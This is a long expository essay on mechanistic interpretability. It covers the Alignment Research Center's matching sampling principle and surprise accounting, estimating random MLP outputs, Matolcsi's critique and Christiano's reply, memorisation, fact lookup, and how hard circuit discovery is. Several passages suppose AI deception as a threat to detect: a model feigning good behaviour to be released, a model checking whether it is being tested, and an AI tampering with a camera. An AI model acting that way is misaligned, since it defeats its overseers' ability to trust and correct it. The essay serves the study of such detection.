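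This conclusion depends on how the circuit was chosen. Suppose the figure had been 42.5%, almost five standard deviations below half. For one circuit picked at random, this would be a suspicious coincidence, even with only 1,024 cases. But if an engineer had tried a million random circuits and kept the one with the lowest average, 42.5% is about what we should expect. Her search, not any pattern among the gates, would then explain the figure. The Center makes the same allowance for training. It wants an explanation to leave out what happened by accident but include any oddity that training selected.

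### An explanation that does as well as sampling

The example suggests a general standard for explanations. People usually estimate a network's average output by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. Detecting a gap of one percentage point this way takes about 10,000 samples. The Center reasons that someone who understood all the structure in the network should be able to estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation, and that anyone who did worse must have missed some structure.

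The Center calls this the matching sampling principle. The principle is that for each type of network M there is an algorithm G, the estimator, and for any weights θ of such a network there is an explanation π with which G meets three requirements. The number ε, which can be as small as we like, sets how accurate the estimate has to be.

- **Length:** the explanation is at most a constant number of times as long as the list of weights, or |π| ≤ O(|θ|).
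- **Running time:** G takes at most O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is a constant times as long as it takes to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- **Squared error:** (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ], where E[M_θ] is the network's true average output and Var[M_θ] is the variance of its output. The right-hand side is the squared error we should expect from 1/ε² samples.

The Center justifies the limit on length with a version of the no-coincidence principle, which holds that it would be an outrageous coincidence if a network's structure took much longer to describe than the network itself takes to write down.

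G must also be mechanistic, though the Center has no formal definition of this requirement. Roughly, G must deduce its estimate from the weights and the explanation, and may not generalise from a sample. Suppose the explanation suggests an average of 0, but G tries a hundred inputs and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. With n-bit inputs, G should return only 100/2ⁿ, because it may not assume that the other inputs give similar outputs. G may still check all 1,024 cases of the 49% circuit, because that involves no inference about unchecked cases.

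If G has time for only 512 of those cases, it can count them and assume that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error will be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for an estimate from 512 random samples. This advantage is modest, which is why the Center aims only to match sampling in general. The advantage can be far larger where a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability separately and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, using about three million samples altogether instead of the roughly 10¹⁸ needed without that knowledge.

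### Why one right answer is not enough

As it stands, the principle is trivially true, because the explanation π could consist of the network's average output, which G would copy. This would be short, fast and perfectly accurate, but it would explain nothing.

The Center's solution is to require answers to many questions. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and G has to estimate the average output for whichever context it receives. The condition on the error becomes

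E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over random contexts. If c has 50 bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible questions. An explanation about as long as GPT-2's list of weights has no room for that many answers, so it has to contain something from which G can work them out.

The Center requires good answers only on average, not for every context. For some networks, the context c could be an arbitrary computer program, and π could not contain any advice about that program because π is fixed before anyone chooses c.

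This fits how people judge explanations elsewhere. A student who has memorised the answer to one exam question may understand nothing, and a teacher can find out by asking her other questions.

A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Such a definition would leave out human understanding, which most of the field wants, because π is only a formal explanation.

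### Measuring what is left in bits

The Center has also proposed a way to compare explanations, called surprise accounting. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about ten. To assess an explanation, we add two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

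The surprise of an explanation is roughly the number of arbitrary choices or coincidences it contains. If we didn't count this surprise, we could remove all other surprise by listing every fact and calling the list an explanation.

The Center's example is a circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Each half of the circuit computes something from the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the results. The inputs can be set in 256 ways. If the output for each setting were a coin toss, the chance that all of them are TRUE would be 2⁻²⁵⁶, so without an explanation there are 256 bits of surprise. The Center then looks for patterns in the gates.

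| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so just noticing the gate reduces the surprise by more than half. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps by itself, since it takes 15 bits to describe and removes about as many bits of surprise. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one half is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

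The Center built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to make the other, so it knows that 23 bits is probably the best possible total. There should be no other structure to find, except by chance. In general, the Center recommends comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two are equal, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

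The same method applies to the 49% circuit. For a random function on 100 bits, an average as low as 49% carries about 4 × 10²⁶ bits of surprise. Specifying which ten of the hundred inputs matter takes about 44 bits. After that, less than one bit of surprise remains, so adding even one more bit to the explanation would not be justified.

If a network has memorised ten thousand randomly matched pairs of words, a list of the pairs leaves no surprise about its behaviour. But the list is about 118,000 bits long, as many bits as the surprise it removes, so the total of description length and remaining surprise is the same with or without it. The Center is willing to accept a lookup table as good enough when nothing has a lower total, but such a table records the behaviour without making it any less surprising overall.

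### Estimating the output of random networks

The best evidence so far for the matching sampling principle comes from untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. They drew the weights at random and tried to estimate the network's average output over random inputs. The estimate had to be accurate for the particular network, not just for random networks on average.

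Their method, cumulant propagation, works without running the network on any input. Cumulants are statistics that describe the shape of a distribution. The simplest are averages, followed by variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and uses them to calculate those of the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output.

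If the algorithm tracked every cumulant, their number would soon become unmanageable. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes a general solution, which is to alternate between carrying out part of the calculation exactly and simplifying the result. Here the algorithm simplifies by ignoring cumulants above a chosen order. This works well in a wide network because each neuron adds up many small, nearly independent contributions, and such sums approximately follow a bell curve.

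Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their best algorithm can reach a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. This holds only when n is large and the required accuracy is high enough.

They also tested networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on a real computer, because the Center has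 not seriously tried to optimise them.

The method did particularly well with rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's value would exceed a high threshold, with a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples. Sampling is useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, because the sample will probably contain none. The method's error was below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

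This result changes what we should count as residual randomness. A random network has no structure in its weights, yet its average output over all inputs can be computed from them with far less work than by running the network. Running it may still be the only way to learn its output on a single input. The algorithm that computes the average has to read every weight, and no shorter list would be enough.

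Nobody knows how to match sampling for random networks as the number of layers grows without limit. Nor does anyone know how to do it for narrow networks as the required accuracy keeps increasing, because the errors in the bell-curve approximation shrink only as the network gets wider.

Trained networks are the most important gap, because they are the ones whose behaviour people need explained. Even very small ones can be hard to explain fully. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm ignores these. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part that training selected and a random part that it left alone. The Center compares the project to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training. It expects the inductive step to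 be much harder. In 2025 the Center reported substantial progress, but no complete solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights.

### Caused, but with no shorter account

In each of the 502 cases where the 49% circuit outputs 1, the output follows from the gates and the input, so these cases are not brute facts. But the number 502 has no explanation shorter than the list of cases. This makes it an example of the condition "not explainable briefly", and we might call it brute relative to short explanations.

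It is harder to know that a particular fact is of this kind. Chaitin (2001), in *Paradoxes of Randomness*, points out that most numbers are random, but we can never prove that a particular number is. More exactly, by Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, any formal theory of arithmetic has a limit c such that the theory cannot prove, for any particular number, that its Kolmogorov complexity is greater than c.

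To see why, suppose that a reliable theory had no such limit. We could then write a short program that searches the theory's proofs until it finds a proof that some string has a complexity above a billion bits, then prints that string. But the program would be far shorter than a billion bits, so the string's complexity would be below a billion bits, contradicting the proof. *On interpreting Chaitin's incompleteness theorem* (1998) disputes the usual view that the limit, c, measures the strength of the theory, but not that c exists.

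The theorem concerns descriptions that may take any amount of time to run, so it does not rule out every proof that a network lacks a quick and useful explanation. But such proofs are also very hard to find. The Center notes that mathematicians cannot prove a lack of structure even in the digits of pi, so it assumes that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out, and revises its estimate if somebody points out more.

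This is a more reasonable attitude to residual randomness than Brown's rule never to conclude that an unexplained fact is brute. We can adopt it because 502 is an ordinary result for a random function and nobody selected the circuit for it. We do not have to claim that no pattern among the 1,024 cases could ever turn up. A researcher could keep looking for a deeper reason without making a logical mistake, but the number is no evidence that she would find one.

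## Facts the network copied from its training data

Everything about the circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs follows from its gates. GPT-2's preference for "Obama" after "Barack" follows from its weights in the same way, but those weights depend on what people wrote on the web, and people wrote it because of an election. Explaining the preference beyond the weights therefore requires facts about American politics.

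David Matolcsi made this example central to his 2025 argument against the plans of the Alignment Research Center, where he used to work. He thought the Center was avoiding the question the example raises, and that the project would most likely fail on that question.

### History that is not in the weights

Economic and political conditions help explain why Obama won the 2008 presidential election, the previous administration's decisions help explain those conditions, and so on back to the Big Bang. None of this history is in GPT-2, and no account of its weights could include it all. Matolcsi concludes that "Obama" usually follows "Barack" is a brute fact for an interpreter, who neither can nor should explain it further.

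Calling the fact "brute" is too strong if it means that the fact has no explanation, since Matolcsi has just given the beginning of one. The pairing is an empirical regularity that the network copied from its training data, and its cause lies in the world. That cause can be explained further, but the explanation would no longer be about the network. Similarly, a doctor who traces a rash to a new brand of soap doesn't investigate why the shop changed its supplier.

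Matolcsi worried that if interpreters allow this exception, they might leave other behaviours unexplained too. Suppose a model has behaved well in every test in which the prompt asked it to. Somebody could call this another regularity copied from the training data, where polite requests usually get cooperative answers, and not investigate further. But a model that was only pretending to be nice, so that its developers would release it, would pass the same tests.

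In both regularities, one kind of output usually follows one kind of input because of training. An interpreter therefore needs to know something more about them to tell which one she may leave unexplained.

### Falling apples and the orbiting Moon

In 2025 the Center planned an automated search for formal explanations that would run alongside a model's training, on a budget equal to some percentage of the training cost. A scoring rule would reward explanations for covering the facts that matter, so that the search dealt with the easiest and most important ones before its budget ran out. The Center did not plan to draw a sharp line between regularities to explain and regularities to accept. The rule would have to treat "Obama" after "Barack" much like an axiom. But if a model was only pretending to be nice, the rule would have to favour breaking its good behaviour down into simpler claims,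 such as that the model seeks power and that pretending helps it get power.

Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a rule. Suppose a network uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but contains nothing that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that just lists them. But a rule that rewarded the connection would lead the search to rediscover Newton's theory, which the network never learned. The search could then take far more compute than training the network did, and it might run out of compute before it found any deception.

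The rule could instead reward only explanations of the model's own thinking, and not explanations of the world. Matolcsi suspected that nobody could separate the two cleanly, and that a model's thinking would contain as many unsolved mysteries as human psychology. He also considered rewarding only explanations the model itself "knows". But one of the networks the Center was studying only picked out the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network knows.

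One of Matolcsi's readers answered that ordinary training already solves this problem. A language model has no room to store "apples fall", "pears fall" and so on as separate facts. Training gives it a general pattern for fruit and a bare association for "Obama", without anyone specifying which facts to treat in which way. A search for explanations might do the same, accepting as axioms only what the network had stored as axioms. Deception would not qualify as an axiom, because a model deceives on purpose, as a result of other things it has learned.

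Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training allocates a network's capacity to whatever improves its predictions. A search for deception has to put effort into something that makes no difference to the model's performance in training, while ignoring countless other things that make no difference either. Copying the training algorithm's choices would not direct the search this way.

### What the Center now takes as given

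The researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2026 was evidently Paul Christiano, the Center's executive director. He draws the same distinction in almost the same words in *returning to arc*.

He now calls the Center's old willingness to leave the value of a chess queen unexplained "scary", because anyone who accepts that value as a bare fact has little reason to demand an explanation for a model's honesty. The Center now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, so researchers may take facts as given only when they concern data from an unknown source.

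On the new view, an interpreter may accept a fact without explanation if people could only have learned it by observation, but not if they could in principle have worked it out. For example, we could only have learned how often web pages mention Barack Obama by looking at them. But how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances of winning follows from things we can write down, however hard the calculation.

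*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by another researcher at the Center, defends treating the world and the model differently. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice, so researchers have to count. The Center's ban on generalising from samples applies only to the model, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. The overview makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading text for models to learn from.

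The overview also describes how the two kinds of reasoning could be combined. Suppose a network's inputs follow a bell curve with a known width but an unknown centre. We can estimate the centre from a sample of inputs, then calculate the network's average output from its weights. This can be much more accurate than running the network on the same sample. For example, if the network fails on any input more than three standard deviations above the centre, it will fail about once in 740 inputs. With a large sample, estimating the failure rate from the centre of the curve gives a squared error about seventy times smaller than counting failures does.

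This gain depends on the inputs following the bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than the curve implies, the estimate will be too low, and examining the network's weights will not reveal the mistake. Questions to a chatbot do not follow a bell curve, and nobody knows a simple formula that describes them.

### Why "the model behaves well" is not a simple fact

The new distinction would not help much if a model's good behaviour could still count as a fact about the data. Christiano answers that the Center prefers simpler facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny set of weights represents it. "Model M always behaves well when we ask it to" is also a short sentence, but it mentions M. To state it as a fact about the data, we would have to specify M, which takes about as many bits as M's weights.

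The good behaviour of a network M would be a basic fact about the data if whoever produced the data drew texts at random, ran M on each one, and kept only those on which M behaved well. It would then need no explanation inside M. But the hypothesis that the data was produced this way is so complicated that no reasonable method of learning from data would adopt it.

An interpreter may therefore accept that polite requests usually get cooperative answers in human writing, but she has to derive M's cooperative answers from the facts about human writing and the computation M performs. If that computation includes a step that checks whether M is in a test, a correct derivation will include that step too. This is a good answer to Matolcsi's worry, at least in principle, because the interpreter doesn't have to accept a regularity about the model.

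Some facts about the data, such as which words are paired in a random list, cannot be simplified. Christiano does not expect misaligned behaviour to be like this. A model has to do interesting internal computation before it can be misaligned in a worrying way, and he thinks an interpreter could derive the behaviour from algorithms for planning, memory and inference.

The new position also reduces Matolcsi's problem of limited effort. The Center now wants one explanation to cover all the structure a model has learned, so researchers don't have to choose which parts of the model to explain. They still have to choose which facts about the world to include, and here Christiano accepts that effort is limited. He proposes learning these facts much as the model does, by training a system to make predictions, until it has learned enough about the environment to predict the model's loss. If separate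 facts about apples and the Moon are enough for that, the search can presumably stop before it finds Newton's law of gravitation.

### What the answer puts off

If the Center fails to explain a chess program, it will no longer be able to attribute the failure to facts about the world. But most of the models people worry about are not like chess programs. In an earlier exchange with Matolcsi, another of the Center's researchers conceded that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid empirical regularities, because any model that posed a serious challenge would have learned from real data.

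According to the overview, the Center has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, although the problem has recently become a series of definite technical questions. *returning to arc* lists success with models trained on real data among the Center's most ambitious goals. Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving these goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

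Replacing the world with a second neural network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs would not avoid the problem. Everything would then be computation, and the Center could try to explain all of it, but the second network would have to learn from real data to produce realistic inputs. An interpreter would find "Barack" and "Obama" paired inside it and face the same problem again.

Models that use tools raise a further difficulty. If a model solves most of the problems in a set by writing and running code, an explanation of its success has to include why the Python interpreter works. If the model searches the web, the explanation has to include what is on the web, and if it asks people for help, something about human nature. The Center's researchers used to reply that an explanation needs no more information than the model has. Matolcsi objected that such an explanation would account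 for the model's expectation of success, whereas the Center wanted to explain the success itself.

Christiano agrees that the success itself needs explaining. He would add facts such as "when I type an expression into the calculator, I get an accurate result" to the learned description of the environment. This works well for a calculator, but it is less clear that it works for people, whose behaviour we often explain by their goals. We expect a shop to have food in the morning because its staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job, even if we don't know where they buy the food.

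Matolcsi gives an example where this kind of explanation would be dangerous. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers can see the diamond only through a camera. "The AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the image equally well whether the AI is protecting the diamond or has tampered with the camera. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job. Christiano replies that even an AI that shares our aims would be unsure whether the AI it builds will share them, and that the Center does not promise its methods will remove this uncertainty.

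The learned description of the environment must also be right about situations outside the sample. Christiano acknowledges in the comments on *returning to arc* that the Center will need learned hypotheses about the real world and will have to care about how they generalise. The new position therefore still requires trusting something that came out of training, but now it is a description of the model's surroundings instead of the model itself. This is an improvement if nothing in the description has been selected to please or deceive its readers.

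### How much a network can memorise

Matolcsi asks why the training data pair "Barack" with "Obama". How GPT-2 stores that pairing, and retrieves it when the input is "Barack", is a separate question. Its answer is in the weights, and calling the pairing an empirical regularity does not provide it.

Neural networks can store facts that have no pattern behind them. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, so one picture of a dog might be labelled "truck" and the next "frog". The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs.

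*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training data a language model can memorise. It defines a text as memorised to the extent that having the model lets us compress the text further. The number of bits needed to record each token is the token's surprise, as in surprise accounting, so a token to which the model gives probability 1 needs no bits.

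Researchers trained transformers on sequences of random tokens, which have an exactly known information content and no pattern to learn. As they increased the amount of data, the number of bits a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Ten thousand randomly matched pairs of words contain 118,000 bits, which would take about 33,000 parameters to store at 3.6 bits per parameter. At the same rate, the largest version of GPT-2 could hold about 5.4 billion bits, or roughly 675 megabytes.

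The rate varies a lot with the task and the type of network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method to random labels, trained transformers of six widths, and found that they stored only about 0.78 bits per additional parameter. It describes the amounts stored as values achieved on the datasets it tried, not as upper limits. At that rate the ten thousand pairs would need about 150,000 parameters, which is still very few for a language model.

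Real text is different because it contains patterns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on text memorise individual examples until their capacity is full, then begin to replace them with patterns that apply more widely. They mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one bit for every 500 tokens of training text. It could have memorised some passages word for word, but not most of the text.

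Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation, because a model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have calculated the answer rather than stored it. For real text, they subtract whatever a larger model, trained on much more data, could also predict. Any such model would predict "Obama" after "Barack", so the pairing would probably count as general knowledge about the source of the data. A random password that appeared in one document would count as memorised. The number of bits a model has memorised therefore does not measure how many empirical regularities it contains.

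### How a network looks up a fact

Some early work suggested that researchers could find where a network stores a fact. In *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, Meng changed activations to find which ones were decisive for a model's factual predictions. He concluded that factual recall is a sparse computation that can be located in the weights of the MLP layers. A related editing method, ROME, makes a small change to those weights to change the model's answer.

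Bau Lab's course notes, *Factual Association*, describe a later study in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights in a different place from where tracing had located it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the original fact was stored, because it may add a new association that overrides the old one without removing it.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how language models complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent mechanisms that work in different ways and each add to the score of the right answer, so no single mechanism would be the whole explanation of "Italy".

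*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) was the most determined attempt to understand how a network stores facts. It studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays, using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The prompts covered 1,500 athletes and three sports (baseball, basketball and American football). The network cannot just attach a sport to each token, because different names share tokens. "Adam Smith", for example, shares one token with "Adam Driver" and another with "Will Smith".

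The team worked out the main stages. Early attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, combine the parts of the name at its last token. The next few MLP layers turn the result into a list of numbers representing the athlete, and a linear calculation on that list gives the sport. When the researchers isolated five MLP layers from the network, those layers could recall the right sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

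But the team could not explain how the neurons in those five layers do it. No single neuron or layer was responsible, and disrupting the connections between the layers damaged the result, so the layers were not just repeating the same job. The team had expected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Other attempts to trace a computation usually rely on finding a few components that produce most of the result, but this computation had no such components.

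Choosing among three sports for 1,500 athletes takes at most about 2,400 bits, and a model of this size could hold about 10 billion at the rate Morris and colleagues measured, so the length of the list was not the obstacle to interpreting it. The other information stored in the same weights was not the only obstacle. Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to match pairs of integers with arbitrary labels. They found these networks no easier to interpret, even though they knew all the data and could generate as much as they liked.

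The researchers' best guess was that there is not much more structure to find. They considered the possibility that the network first scrambles each name into an arbitrary code and then looks up the answer for that code. In that case the intermediate steps would have no meaning. An interpreter could list the inputs and outputs, but anything left over would be random.

A failed search is weak evidence that there is no further structure, and the team did not claim to have ruled it out. But there is also a reason to expect the search to fail here. Nothing about the name "Michael Jordan" makes basketball more likely than baseball, so the network can't learn a rule for the answer and has to store it. Training selects weights that give the right answers, regardless of whether they store those answers in an orderly way.

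In late 2025, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues wrote in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that the mechanisms behind fact storage were still unclear. They constructed MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts. People can understand a layer they have built this way, but it need not resemble the layers that training produces.

Nanda and colleagues recommended that interpreters treat the early layers as a lookup table and study how later layers use their output. Interpreters already treat the token embedding table this way. Few people ask why the embedding for "Barack" has the values it does, as long as they can tell what the rest of the network does with them.

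## Explanations that exist but cannot be found or understood

Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and publishes only the product, which has 600 digits. The two factors fully explain why this number is not prime. They fit on one page, most schoolchildren could follow the explanation, and a computer can check it in a moment. But no existing computer could find the factors in a reasonable time by any known method.

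Step (4) of the argument is that we can find and understand the explanation of a behaviour. The 600-digit number has an explanation that we could easily understand but cannot find. We can easily print an execution trace with a billion multiplications, but nobody can understand it.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons. Their simplest question is whether, for a given network, input and number u, there is a circuit of at most u neurons that on its own gives the same output as the whole network.

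Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it. But a network of 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ possible subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so trying them all is hopeless. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a suitable circuit exists is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems in the class NP. A method that always solved it in polynomial time would also lead to fast methods for sudokus of any size and thousands of other problems in scheduling, routing and design. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can give the right answer for every network.

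Interpretability researchers usually want a circuit that matches the network on every input. Finding one is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means confirming that no input makes it disagree with the network. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a network on the test inputs but fail on others. A narrow choice of test inputs could also cause this, even if the search were easy.

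Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network is shallow. No fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also hard.

Some more modest questions are easy. A researcher can quickly find every neuron that responds strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another by running the network on those inputs. She can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. One way is to list the neurons in any order and remove the first half. If the output stays the same, she removes half of the rest, and if it changes, she puts half of the removed neurons back. By repeating this, she can find such a neuron among a million in about 20 tests. But the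 resulting circuit may contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

### What cheap searches miss

Many practical methods go through a network's components one at a time and remove each one that makes little difference to the output. A toy network from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows how this can go wrong. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It combines the outputs of six components with XOR, so two equal outputs cancel:

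- component 1 outputs x₂;
- components 2 and 3 both output x₁;
- components 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂;
- component 6 always outputs 0.

The network's output is therefore always x₂. Component 1 alone would produce this output, but removing components one at a time eliminates only component 6. Components 2 to 5 cancel in pairs, so removing any one of them leaves its partner uncancelled and makes the output wrong. The method stops with five components left.

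Components 2 and 4 also form a circuit that gives the right answer, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Both are necessary for this circuit to work, but an interpreter who found it would describe an indirect computation when a direct one exists.

Hadad and colleagues use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous region of inputs. In their experiments on image-recognition networks, tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by ordinary sampling methods. But their stronger guarantees require a lot of computation. In a network with 1,000 components, about ten checks are enough to find a quasi-minimal circuit, while making sure that no single component is dispensable could take on the order of a million, and each check may be slow.

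Researchers also continue to develop methods for much larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of locations it examines in the model. This is consistent with the hardness results, because the method infers which neurons are connected but does not guarantee the smallest circuit.

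### Why trained networks may be easier

NP-completeness is a claim about the worst case. Mathematicians prove it by showing how to turn any puzzle of a known hard type into a network whose small circuits correspond to the puzzle's solutions. Training on text might never produce such a network.

Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve logical puzzles with huge numbers of variables. The programs can do this because puzzles from real chips have structure they can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the question about a single input into such a puzzle and use the same programs.

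They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far "speaks against this", since existing methods often produce circuits that disagree with one another or fail to reproduce the behaviour. The disagreements are weak evidence, because two methods could return different circuits without either having failed. The small XOR network discussed earlier contained 85 circuits that worked perfectly. The failures to reproduce behaviour are stronger evidence, though they may be due to flaws in particular methods.

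Someone interpreting a network also rarely needs the smallest circuit, since one that is 10% larger may be just as informative. Under standard assumptions, the hardness results therefore rule out a fast method that always finds the best circuit, but not one that usually finds a good circuit in the networks people train.

### Building the explanation during training

Anyone who chose the two primes, or watched them being chosen, knows the factors without having to search for them. Cryptography can similarly hide a network's structure from anyone who sees only the finished weights. Partly for this reason, the Alignment Research Center wants to build explanations during training.

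The Center calls this the "train and explain" version of its matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T starts from a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the random choices during training, and produces the weights T(s). The conjecture is that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that starts from the same seed and produces an explanation E(s) in at most a constant multiple of the training time, or Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)). Estimates based on these explanations must be as accurate as sampling, on average over seeds and questions about the network.

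The idea is that training builds up structure through many small changes to the weights, so an observer could update the explanation after each change instead of searching the finished network from scratch. If explaining took as long as training, the total computing time would double. The Center considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe, but a "constant number of times" the training time could also mean a hundred times.

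An observer may also learn things that nobody could easily confirm from the weights. In the earlier example, someone who watched the engineer keep the most extreme of a million random circuits could report that its average was due to luck. But there may be no short proof of this from the circuit itself, so the estimator has to use the report without proof. The Center accepts this because its accuracy requirement covers the whole process, including the algorithm that produces the explanation.

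The hardness results do not refute the conjecture, because they concern finding the smallest circuit in a finished network. But there is little direct evidence for the conjecture. The Center's successes with random networks do not test it, because those networks are not trained and an explaining algorithm has nothing to discover. In the Center's unfinished work on networks with a trained last layer, the explanation consists of tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. The Center believed that an algorithm could learn these tables alongside training, but did not yet have an efficient way to calculate the average output from them.

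The Center has also considered a more general approach, in which the explanation would be a compressed version of the network. Its 2025 post calls it "unclear" whether an explaining algorithm would have time to find the compression. Even if the approach worked, it would require access to the training process, so researchers could explain GPT-2 this way only if they had a detailed record of its training or repeated it.

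### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Step (4) requires people to understand an explanation as well as find it. The main threat to this step is alien concepts, which matter to a network's computation but which no human could learn. A single important alien concept would refute the strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism that Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose.

The weak principle, that people can understand most of the important behaviour, would still hold if a network used a few alien concepts, but not if it depended mainly on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue for either principle, but invite others to state both precisely and prove them. They say that a convincing case against the weak principle should make researchers consider changing direction.

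Both principles apply only to intelligences within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave undefined. Until somebody defines it, a defender of the principles could answer any counterexample by saying the system belongs to a different class. The word "most" also needs a measure, and they suggest the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can account for. By that measure, people might understand 99.9% of what a model does and still miss the one input in a million on which it does something dangerous.

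The best reason they give for optimism is an analogy with computing from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps a mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same class, given enough time, concise explanations and tools such as external memory. But a person with enough paper and patience can imitate GPT-2 by doing every multiplication by hand, and she would end up with a record of the steps. Imitating a system is therefore not enough to understand it, and the analogy does not supply what else is needed.

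It would also be hard to show that a particular concept is alien. If a pupil fails to learn it, the teaching may have been bad, or the pupil may have lacked some background. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves stress that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with. A chess position that a grandmaster understands at a glance may mean nothing to a beginner.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

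AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). This suggests that a machine can arrive at many of our concepts by itself, at least in chess.

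In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. To choose a move, AlphaZero searches many possible continuations and selects one. The researchers looked for directions in activation space that distinguished AlphaZero's activations along the selected continuation from those along worse ones, and treated each direction as a candidate concept.

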